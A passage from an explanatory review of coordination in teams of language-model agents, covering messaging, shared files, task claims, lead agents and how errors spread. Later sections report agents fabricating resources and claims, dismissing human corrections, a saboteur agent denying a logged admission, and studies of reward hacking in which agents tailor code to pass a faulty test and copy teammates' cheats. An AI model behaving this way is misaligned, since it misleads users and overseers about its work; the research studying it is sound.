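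An orchestrator starts with both requirements, so it doesn't depend on an agent's decision to share them. In a chat, typed messages with a mandatory field for the sender's requirement might also ensure that each agent shares its own, but Mediratta and colleagues didn't test typed messages.

### Messages that arrive too late

Another weakness of the ordinary chat was that agents often read messages late or not at all. The researchers found this by comparing the times of messages and edits in the Opus 4.8 runs. Both agents wrote to each other in 94 per cent of runs, and most sent their first message before they edited anything. But agents had to fetch their messages, and they mostly did so at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread. They read only 21 to 23 per cent of messages before making their own first edit, and more than a quarter of messages arrived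 after the receiver had finished.

The messages were better than in the older study, where Khatua and colleagues reported vague and inaccurate ones. Of the ordinary conversations about contradictory pairs, 88 per cent dealt with the code that both agents needed to change, and in 59 per cent the agents agreed on specific names, data formats or a division of the work. For complementary pairs, the figures were 76 and 74 per cent. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with a human reader on 27 of 30 sample conversations.

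Delivering messages automatically would keep them from going unread, but it may not help agents succeed together. In CooperBench, software put every message into the receiver's context at its next step, and joint success still didn't improve. The models there were older and the messages were often poor, so the two studies don't show whether automatic delivery would help agents that write good messages.

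Agreements often failed too. Among contradictory runs in which the agents had reached a concrete agreement, 61 per cent ended in a merge conflict, and only 19 per cent of those passed. In some runs, both agents implemented the agreed design, and their versions clashed over variable names, quotation marks or the order of a few lines. In others, each left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the contested code. These agents often knew what the code should do but hadn't settled who would write it, whereas the agents in the CooperBench example had settled only who would edit which lines.

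Some of these failures may be due more to the merging software than to the agents. When a plain merge failed, a model with only half a billion parameters tried to reconcile the two versions. A stronger model might well have recognised that both versions implemented the same design and kept one. The researchers didn't test this, but the success of the serial handoff suggests that a capable agent can often fit a second change into code that already contains the first.

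Mediratta and colleagues also tested whether more disciplined use of the chat would help. With free messaging, agents were told to check for messages periodically, and at least before making decisions about interfaces and before finishing. With explicit synchronisation points, agents still wrote in free text, but each had to send its plan and read its partner's before starting, exchange messages after every significant change, and confirm its assumptions before finishing.

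The synchronisation points produced many more agreements. For Opus 4.8, the share of conversations that reached one rose from 46 to 72 per cent on contradictory pairs and from 57 to 90 per cent on complementary pairs. Joint success rose much less, from 20 to 22 per cent on contradictory pairs and from 63 to 71 per cent on complementary pairs, and neither change was statistically significant. For the downloadable models, joint success rose three points on contradictory pairs and fell two on complementary pairs, changes that could also be due to chance. Their average cost on contradictory pairs rose from 1.30 to 1.52 times a single agent's.

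Ordinary chat worked best when the synchronisation points were combined with a separate inbox for each agent instead of a shared file. With this arrangement, Opus 4.8 passed 32 per cent of contradictory pairs, twice as many as when the agents were unaware of each other. It also passed 77 per cent of complementary pairs, as many as with the serial handoff. The improvement on contradictory pairs was barely statistically significant, and the arrangement cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent.

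These synchronisation points existed only in the instructions, and the software let an agent carry on without reading anything. The software could have blocked all edits until both agents had read each other's plans, much as Bollig and colleagues' generated programs make an agent wait for a message. An agent could still have ignored its partner's plan after reading it.

### Agreement without negotiation

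Agents with enough shared information may not need to negotiate. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this in November with simulated robots on a grid. Each robot in a team of two to six had to reach a different goal, and the team's time was the number of steps until the last robot arrived. Every robot had its own copy of the same language model and knew the full map, including every robot's distance to every goal. The robots exchanged goal rankings once. If several wanted the same goal, each named the robot that should have it, without discussion.

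Suppose robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. The team finishes in eight steps if robot 1 takes G, because robot 2 has to walk to H, but in only five if robot 2 takes G. Two copies of a model that work this out will both assign G to robot 2, even though robot 1 is closer to it.

With five of the seven models, the robots agreed on more than 90 per cent of conflicts at the first attempt, and with Gemma 4 12B they agreed on 99 per cent. With the two Llama models, they agreed on 71 and 61 per cent. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they chose at random, so the weaker Llama model wasn't much better than chance. If the robots disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the software picked a winner at random.

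A fixed rule can guarantee agreement without any model calls, for example by always giving the goal to the lowest-numbered robot. Sinishaw and colleagues therefore compared the models' choices with this rule, starting from the same rankings. The models' choices reduced the team's average time in every case, by 0.3 to 2.8 steps. Teams running on the two Gemma models averaged about 13.8 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment.

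This fits the large improvement in ParallACT when agents knew each other's requirements. If two copies of a model have the same information and a clear common goal, each can often predict what the other will choose. But the robots had an easier problem than the coding agents. They knew all the relevant distances, had only a few possible answers, and could compare those answers by counting steps. Two coding agents may agree on the best design and still write code that doesn't merge.

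For example, Opus 4.8 solved the pair of tasks involving the function for checking variable names as a single agent and in all eight arrangements in which agents took turns. It failed in every parallel arrangement, including the one in which both agents knew both requirements and could discuss them.

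## When do shared files, claims on work or a lead agent beat messages?

In ParallACT, agents did much better when the second agent could read the first agent's finished code than when both had to explain their plans in messages. Developers can extend this idea by letting agents share files while they work. They can also give agents a tool for claiming tasks, or put one agent in charge. Most working systems combine several of these methods with some kind of chat, so it is often hard to tell which part helps.

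### What agents send as a team grows

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of one to sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote small Python programs. They turned the log of each run into a temporal network, in which agents and files are points joined by timestamped links. A message links one agent to another, a write links an agent to a file, and a read links a file to an agent. If agent A writes the time zone into a file and agents B and C open it, the network contains one write and two reads. A network of agents alone would show no contact between the three.

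The teams worked on two kinds of task. In the distributed task, the researchers split the specification of one function into four parts, including the rules for valid orders and the calculation of discounts. No agent knew who held which part. In the chained task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbours on what would pass between them.

On the distributed task, teams that could use any channel sent an average of 6.1 messages with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. Much of this growth came from first contacts. Two agents form two pairs of sender and receiver, while eight form 56, so messages per pair fell from about three to 1.3. Destefanis and Aste collected the data twice. In one collection, 90 per cent of the pairs that ever communicated had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In the other, teams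 of eight took about three times as long. Destefanis and Aste call this a round of introductions, although they recorded only who sent messages to whom, not their content.

Overstaffing also increased the number of messages. The specification had only four parts, so four agents in a team of eight held none of it. These agents sent 62 per cent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

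On a longer chain with sixteen steps, where even a team of sixteen had work for every agent, the number of messages stopped growing after eight agents. Teams sent 21.4 messages per run with four agents, 47.0 with eight and 46.8 with sixteen. The largest teams relied mainly on broadcasts, which rose from 12.3 per run with eight agents to 34.0 with sixteen, while direct messages fell from 34.6 to 12.2.

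Destefanis and Aste conclude that the extra messaging work from adding agents falls to zero in the largest teams. This is true of writing messages but not of reading them, since a broadcast in a team of sixteen has fifteen recipients. If every agent reads every broadcast, message deliveries rise from about 121 to 522 per run, or from 15 to 33 per agent.

The message counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. One configuration of the distributed task averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other, with the same model and prompts. Results for the chained task were much more stable.

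### Why the task decides whether files save money

The researchers also varied what agents could do with files. Some teams could write only the finished program, some could use files as they liked, and some had to put everything they wanted to share into files.

Requiring agents to use files cut output tokens on the distributed task by about 25 per cent with four agents and 42 per cent with eight, compared with letting them choose freely. On the chained task, the requirement raised output tokens by about 17 per cent with four agents and 10 per cent with eight.

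The difference comes from how many agents need the same information. In the distributed task, an agent that holds the discount rule has to share it with the whole team, which can take seven nearly identical direct messages or one file. In the chained task, usually only the next agent needs a result, and it already receives that result as a file, so requiring more files adds work and replaces few messages. With sixteen agents on the long chain, the requirement raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded with or without it.

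Agents also reread less cached text with files. With eight agents on the distributed task, the amount fell from 10.5 million to 6.6 million tokens per run. Both tasks are artificial and the study used only one model, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. To check whether mandatory files would help, a developer can let a team of agents choose its own channels for a few runs. If the agents mostly send direct messages, mandatory files will probably save money.

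### A store that agents have to look at again

An agent receives pushed messages automatically, but it has to open a file to see what's in it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* that this difference matters a lot. They gave four agents a store for intermediate results and described it as part of each agent's own workspace. The prompts didn't mention other agents.

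Two of the four needed each other's results. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another had to add up the digits of 659838 (39). Neither knew the other's number, but each had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. Both saved their own sum, checked the store again, found the missing sum and submitted the right answer.

The researchers built the experiment twice, independently. Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other when they shared a store, but never when their stores were private. Success depended on one sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The agents still looked at the store when they started,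 but they stopped before the useful entry appeared.

Agents can work without messages if they can see from the shared work what needs fixing. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026), agents scheduled meetings by editing a shared timetable. Software scored each part of the timetable for faults such as double bookings, agents proposed changes to the worst parts, and the software accepted only changes that improved the score. This method solved 48.5 per cent of the scheduling problems, compared with 11.1 per cent for agents that talked to each other and 1.5 per cent for agents working under a manager.

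The software's checks may explain much of this gap. Rodriguez points out that the conversational system had no such score for choosing between proposals. The method also relies on problems being local, so that fixing one part of the timetable rarely breaks another. By contrast, changing the time zone in a shop's export file can break programs that the agent making the change has never seen.

Agents can also overwrite each other's results in a shared store, whereas a chat keeps every message. In the run with the digit sums, the other two agents were working out unrelated sequences, and both saved their answer under the name "eighth_term". The second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The first agent noticed that 77 was wrong for its own task and ignored it, but it might have missed the mistake on a harder task.

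### Claims that software can refuse

A claim on work is a recorded notice that one agent has taken a file or task. In a chat, two agents can claim the same work, as when B and C both announce that they will update the shop's documentation. A claim tool prevents this by giving the file to one agent and returning an error to the other.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) combines such a tool with a shared folder. Software merges simultaneous edits to the same file character by character, so no agent's text is lost. But the merged program may not run, for example if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function in the same place. AgentRoom therefore adds tools for claiming files, broadcasting notes and seeing what the other agents are doing.

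Cho and Lee give a simple formula for how often agents collide without claims. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the probability that at least two pick the same file is

1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two choose the same file is 20 per cent with two agents, 52 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Agents given the same task probably choose the same file more often, because they tend to start in the same place.

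In the main experiment, the task was to build a financial ledger with several currencies and at least fifteen files. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of requirements, design and code | 0.333 | not tested |
| Two agents in separate folders, merged at the end | 0.456 | 0.383 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 0.530 |
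| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.575 | 0.657 |
| Shared folder and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 0.579 |
| Shared folder, instructions, and tools for claims and notices | 0.669 | 0.662 |

Cho and Lee credit the explicit coordination more than the shared folder. Among Sonnet pairs sharing a folder, adding the tools raised the average score the most, from 0.588 to 0.669, but these averages come from 7 and 14 runs, and the difference could be due to chance. For Haiku, the shared folder alone scored almost as well as the full system. The clearest result is that Sonnet pairs with the full system beat pairs in separate folders, but these two setups differ in the folder, the instructions and the tools. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the full system than for claims on work in particular.

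The fixed sequence's low score should also be interpreted cautiously because it comes from only six runs. In four of them, the agent assigned to write the code stopped after producing a one-file skeleton. Across four tasks and three models, single agents stopped early in the same way in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 for pairs using AgentRoom.

In a smaller comparison, Cho and Lee tested claims on a larger task, a trading platform. In one run, two agents broadcast their claims as free text at the same time, and neither noticed the conflict. That run scored 0.088 and passed no tests, while all seven runs with the claim tool succeeded. Only two runs used text claims, so the comparison shows how such claims can fail but not how often they do.

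AgentRoom doesn't stop an agent from editing a file it hasn't claimed, which seems useful. In one case, an agent corrected an error in a teammate's file, which a strict lock would have prevented. Across 65 runs, an average of 11 per cent of the changed files had no claim. Runs with at least one such file scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.58 for runs with none. The unclaimed edits may not have caused the higher scores, but there is no sign here that they did harm.

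Claims on work didn't make larger teams worthwhile on this task. With Sonnet, the score fell from 0.669 for two agents to 0.553 for three and 0.489 for four, while the number of messages rose steeply. The researchers don't know whether the single broadcast channel caused the decline.

### A chat, direct messages and a typed board

Much larger teams can still make progress on bigger jobs. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft ran up to 1,024 agents without an orchestrator. In each of five tasks, the agents had six hours to rebuild a large program, such as the document converter pandoc, by running the original and observing what it does.

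The agents have several ways to coordinate, each for a different purpose:

- **A chat channel** carries announcements to the team. Agents receive these messages between turns, so the messages don't interrupt their work.
- **Direct messages** reach an agent during its turn. The prompt reserves them for urgent cases, such as two agents being about to edit the same thing.
- **A shared board** holds short typed entries. CLAIM means that an agent is working on something, FACT that it has confirmed something, and FAIL that an approach didn't work. Other types cover observations and completed changes.
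- **A Git repository**, which stores every version of the code, holds the work itself. Agents edit their own copies and merge them into a main version.

Most board entries are limited to 100 characters, plus optional details that other agents can open. The software shows recent entries to every agent, and agents can search the rest. Entries combine a type label with free text. The label FAIL means other agents should stop trying an approach, but the text after it still has to identify the approach clearly.

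A CLAIM on the board is also weaker than a claim in AgentRoom, because the board's software accepts overlapping claims. The agents are supposed to settle these by direct message. In one run, two agents found that their work overlapped, and one changed its scope to a complementary part.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average share of tests passed on the five tasks rose from 19.31 per cent for one agent to 20.68 for eight, 26.52 for 32 and 28.78 for 128. On pandoc, it rose from 33.89 per cent for one agent to 50.94 for 128 and 55.06 for 1,024. Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, a team of 128 passed 30 per cent of the tests within half an hour, while a team of eight needed an hour and a half.

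These gains took a lot of extra computation. To reduce collisions, the researchers started the agents one by one, every 30 seconds in the first hour. Even with this staggered start, the team of 128 had about 700 agent-hours available, compared with six for the single agent. Agensh therefore makes sense for work with a tight deadline and a large budget.

The results don't show which channel was responsible, because all the teams had the same tools and the researchers didn't test removing the chat or the board. They also didn't compare Agensh with an orchestrator leading a team of the same size. The experiment does show that a team can grow to 1,024 agents without a central agent handing out the work.

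The agents developed some structure as the teams grew. In the team of 128, two agents working on pandoc agreed that the author of a change would update and test it, then send the identifier of that version to a colleague, who would check and merge it. Other agents adopted the procedure. With 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging. An agent with code to merge could ask several of them, hand the code to the first that replied and cancel the other requests. Free text let the agents invent these procedures, but the pandoc procedure also used an exact identifier, so the colleague could check the version itself instead of relying on a description of it.

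### A rounding rule that nobody owned

Claims divide up files and tasks, but some mistakes are in how those pieces fit together. Destefanis and Aste found an example in an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs, while teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten.

Every failure involved rounding. Step 7's instructions were to pass on the tax unrounded, and step 8's were to round every figure once at the end. Suppose an invoice has three tax amounts of $0.334 each. Rounding them separately gives 3 × $0.33 = $0.99, while adding them first gives $1.002, which rounds to $1.00. The tests required exact answers, so a one-cent difference was enough to fail.

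In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could combine the two instructions. In the teams of eight, each agent had only one instruction. All ten teams of eight discussed rounding and sent more messages than the teams of four, but none agreed on a rule. The agents could also use shared files, so a better channel wouldn't have solved the problem without someone responsible for the rule that connected the two steps.

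### A coordinator in name only

In some runs, Destefanis and Aste told one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator. They expected this to help most when two agents had contradictory rules about which orders were valid.

Having a coordinator made no reliable difference. The coordinator didn't become a centre of communication, and when the researchers repeated the eight-agent version under stricter conditions, teams without a coordinator succeeded in 69 of 91 runs and teams with one in 69 of 93. Success is an imperfect measure of decision quality, because a team could settle the disagreement properly and still fail by choosing the rule that the tests didn't use.

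The test also used a weak form of leadership. Only the coordinator's prompt mentioned its role. The other agents had no instructions to report to it, and the software still let every agent write to every other. An orchestrator with real control decides what each agent works on and receives the results, as in ParallACT, where the orchestrator had both requirements. Destefanis and Aste didn't test this kind of leader, so their result shows only that the title of coordinator has little effect on its own.

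### What a real lead adds

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directs the work. In decentralised teams, agents exchange messages as equals. Hybrid teams do both. In independent teams, agents work without communicating and software combines their results. The researchers tested 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and models from three companies. Every arrangement had the same computing budget, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

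The best arrangement depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, centralised teams scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On web browsing, where agents can search in different directions, decentralised teams scored 9.2 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. These are relative changes, so a rise from 20 to 36 per cent is an 80 per cent gain.

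Kim and colleagues also measured how far individual mistakes spread into the final result. By their measure, mistakes grew 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch some of them before combining the work. This supports having someone check the parts, but it isn't evidence against chat, because the independent agents didn't communicate.

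Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a task. Models have improved a great deal since the study, so many tasks that benefited from a team in 2025 may now suit a single agent. The researchers' statistical model correctly identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing, but it explained only 37 per cent of the variation in performance. It is therefore more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting how well it will do.

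Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests one possible reason a lead helps. Agents already work well with tools, and they can work efficiently with another agent if they treat it like a tool, giving it a defined input and getting a defined output back. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A lead turns most of the team's interactions into the easier, tool-like kind.

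### How a team of 1,000 agents kept track

Anthropic used both a lead agent and shared state for a very large job, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents had to write the proof in Lean, the language Bollig and colleagues used to check their own proofs.

According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts to prove results with several agents failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. The Columbia University group's platform, also called Prove2Me, records these dependencies in a shared graph. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and the graph links each statement to the pieces it needs. An agent looking for work can ask for unproved pieces that are ready to work on, instead of searching old messages to find them.

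Dozens of agents used this platform to complete the proof in August 2026, after 11 days and 13 million lines of code. They wrote the statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. According to Anthropic, people only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The software stored statements and proofs in separate files, which Anthropic says made checking faster and used less computing power. An agent could therefore build on a statement without opening its proof, much as C could use A's file if a label gave the time zone.

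*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers later reproduced the proof without Prove2Me. Each agent had its own computing environment and could merge its proofs into a common Git repository, where software checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The developers chose a database partly because it can handle simultaneous changes from 1,000 agents.

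Unlike the coordinator in Destefanis and Aste's experiment, the lead had a role that the whole team knew about. The lead had instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and ask it about any unclear task. The team could set up everything else as it liked.

The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the August run, and the proof was a seventh as long. The new arrangement can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the agents also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. The task also suits a large team unusually well. Lean can check each proof automatically, so an agent doesn't have to trust another agent's message that a proof is finished. The coding agents in CooperBench had no comparable way to check their partner's promises.

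### Choosing a channel for each kind of information

Messages are most useful for news that another agent needs soon and wouldn't think to look for. In the export example, B should message A as soon as it finds out that the accounts program reads the same file. Messages also work well for questions and conflicting plans, and should preferably go only to the agents concerned. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) describes software, tested in two simulated environments, that checks agents' plans before they act, for example to see whether enough agents will be in the right place at the same time. If it predicts a failure, it opens a temporary channel for the agents involved and tells them what is likely to go wrong. This improved the agents' success but required more messages and more decisions.

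Shared files work better than messages for information that many agents need, or that someone will need later. For example, the time zone of the export belongs in a file that every agent reads before starting and again before finishing. If only the next agent needs a result and already receives it as a file, another shared file mostly adds overhead.

Claims are useful when agents choose their own work from a common pool, especially if several are likely to start in the same place. The software should refuse a second claim on the same item, but a complete ban on editing other agents' files could prevent useful repairs. When two agents' parts have to fit together, the claim should also cover the connection between them. Otherwise, a team can assign every step of an invoice calculation but leave no agent responsible for rounding.

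A lead agent is most likely to help when the job divides into fairly separate parts and someone has to check that the results fit together. It needs to know every part's requirements and have the authority to assign work or send it back. A lead can also become a bottleneck, which is why Zhan and colleagues didn't use one. If nearly every step depends on the previous one, a single agent will probably do better than any of these teams.

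## How do mistakes and bad habits spread in a channel everyone reads?

In the export job, a chat let B warn its teammates about the accounts department's program as soon as it found out. A mistake would spread just as quickly. Suppose B misreads an old comment in the code and posts "accounts no longer uses this file". A deletes the old date column and writes in the documentation that accounts doesn't need it. C writes in its summary that no other program depends on the export. An agent that joins the next day finds three statements that agree, all based on one misread comment.

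*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim spreads. It enters other agents' contexts, they treat it as evidence, and each repetition makes it look more credible. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents store unverified claims and reuse them, so a claim can persist after the original conversation ends.

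Agreement among agents can be weak evidence even when they haven't read each other's messages, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started a team of 30 agents on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

Models seldom give in to a majority on a single question. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) puts the rate at 13.3 per cent, rising to 17.4 per cent when the majority appeared to be other AI systems. But agents in a team respond to each other many times, and small tendencies can add up. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports on groups of identical agents that each settled on one of two opinions. A group that settled on one opinion after starting evenly split could settle on the other if enough agents started with it. This happened only with some models and some pairs of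 opinions.

### How fast an error travels

In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next, so an error can spread only in that order. Each agent usually receives the original request and everything earlier agents wrote, as *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes, so it can correct a mistake or build on it. If a check after B's step catches the false claim about accounts, no later agent sees it. The drawback is that few agents get the chance to notice the error, whereas in a chat the claim also reaches any agent that knows it is false.

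Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, compared communication layouts in six frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The error advanced one agent at a time in chains, but spread within three steps where agents broadcast to each other. It eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some with agents assigned to review the work.

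Their model of the spread shows why repetition matters. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − (1 − β × s₁(t)) × (1 − β × s₂(t)) × …]

The product covers every agent whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one of them, if it holds the claim, passes it on in that round, and δ is the chance that agent i drops the claim. The best fit for β was 0.92 in the chain but only 0.37 in the open layout, where all agents read each other, so a single message was much less persuasive there. But an agent that reads messages from three agents holding the claim has a 1 − 0.63³ = 75 per cent chance of adopting it in one round, and with five such agents the chance is 90 per cent. By the end, 98 per cent of agents held the claim in the open layout and 92 per cent in the chain. The formula treats each repetition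 as a new chance to persuade, even if all the messages have the same source, and it closely matched the observed spread.

These results probably overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because the error was in an agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as a message, it corrupted the final result in at most 12 per cent of runs in most setups.

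In the two frameworks with a lead agent, an error that started with that agent reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 10 per cent of the team in one framework and 16 per cent in the other.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, also found that the routes between agents affect how far an idea spreads. They gave one of six coding agents an idea to promote, such as the welfare of whales, and let it send direct messages. The idea spread much less when it had to pass through a single intermediary than when the agent could write to everyone. However, the researchers had refined the messages for the open layout, which biased the comparison somewhat towards more spread in that layout.

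### The contact list that never existed

In June 2025, four agents in the AI Village, a project in which agents share a group chat, were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, even though several people told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk.

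Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the search took more than eight hours, and attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement. The village ran for two hours a day at the time, so this was about four full days of work.

Mistakes also spread through the agents' memory files. The other agents tended to believe what o3 made up and record it in their own files, which they read again in later sessions. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a log of the project, quotes an organiser trying to correct a related belief, that the agents had lost responses to a sign-up form. He told them that one agent had probably made this up and that all of them had then recorded it.

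Copying was useful in a later contest to play the most games in a week. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without this sharing, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. An agent that copies a tip about a game soon finds out from its own score whether the tip was good. The agents looking for the contact list had no such test, because a failed search could always mean they had looked in the wrong place.

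Tekofsky describes these incidents as proof that such things can happen, not as measurements of how often they do. Later models did better. GPT-5.2, for example, had not invented resources as o3 had. AI Digest removed o3 from the village because it kept spreading false information.

### When the shared notes are wrong

A false entry in shared notes can do more lasting damage than a false message because later agents read it as settled. Agents often lose the original doubts about an entry when they summarise their memory. Kozobarich followed the village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a 2026 article in the magazine *Asterisk*. One agent in the village wrote that a stale note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later".

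In one case, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, then offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and noted that all future emails should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

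A shared record doesn't always settle a dispute. During a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was one. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, and Opus 4.6 produced the log with the message's timestamp. Sonnet denied everything, some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information, even though the log was correct.

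Corrections from people can fail in the same way. The agents once spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist, and when people told them so, they took it as gaslighting. An agent's history of the village later presented the incident as the moment when the agents chose to trust their collective experience over official statements. Kozobarich also found that agents wrote guides and lists of lessons that their successors never opened, so a correction that exists only in the notes may have no effect.

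### How cheating spread between coding agents

Agents can pick up ways of working from each other as well as beliefs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording their designs and predictions before running them.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited code tailored to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke the rule against tailored code to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, software marked each entry in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. The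 table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a working cheat by an unnamed author | 20% |
| The task and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
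| A team record containing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The 94 and 4 per cent come from teams in which cheating began without a planted example. Agents may have been more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, which would exaggerate the contrast. But when Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, cheating rose from 44 to 96 per cent for this model, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

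Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, 30 per cent of agents were cheating four rounds after the first cheat. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But the effect depended heavily on the task. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

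### What the shared record adds

Part of this effect occurs without teammates. An agent working alone cheated more often once it had the information that passing the visible tests was enough, or an example of a method that worked. In that experiment, attributing the method to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. The shared record mattered because it showed one agent's method to the whole team, usually along with the system's approval.

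Cheating also spread through the networks, where each agent saw only six others, so it doesn't require a record that everyone reads. It spread without conversation too. When the cheating agent recommended its method in a team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. The shared files and repositories that work better than chat for many purposes can therefore also spread bad habits.

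The habit persisted less when a new agent took over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent started the new problem with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found similar copying in other arrangements. They trained small models until the models cheated, then gave the code those models wrote to other models as examples. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85 per cent of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent. Vaid's experiments suggest almost the opposite ranking of the two companies' models, so neither study shows that one company's agents are safe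 in general.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows. Suppose a small share x of the accepted solutions are cheats, and each agent reads k solutions before writing its own. About kx of the agents see a cheat, and a share θ of those copy it, so new cheats come from about kθx of the agents. If agents that see no cheat succeed at a rate u, cheats make up roughly kθx/u of the next round's accepted solutions. Cheating therefore grows if kθ/u is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If agents read five solutions and copy a lone cheat 10 per cent of the time, kθ/u is 0.63 on an easy task where u is 0.8, and 1.67 on a hard one where u is 0.3. Cheating fades on the easy task because agents produce enough good solutions to shrink the cheats' share. An open channel raises k, but it may lower θ, because one cheat among many examples may be less persuasive.

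Bad habits also spread under structured orchestration. When a model that had learned to cheat wrote the plans, every coding model tested followed some of its dishonest suggestions. Several orchestrators also gave more work to a cheating coder than to its honest counterpart, probably because its record of passed tests looked better. A separate checking agent blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most checkers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so checks work better when the checker hasn't seen an earlier approval.

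### A channel that nobody approved

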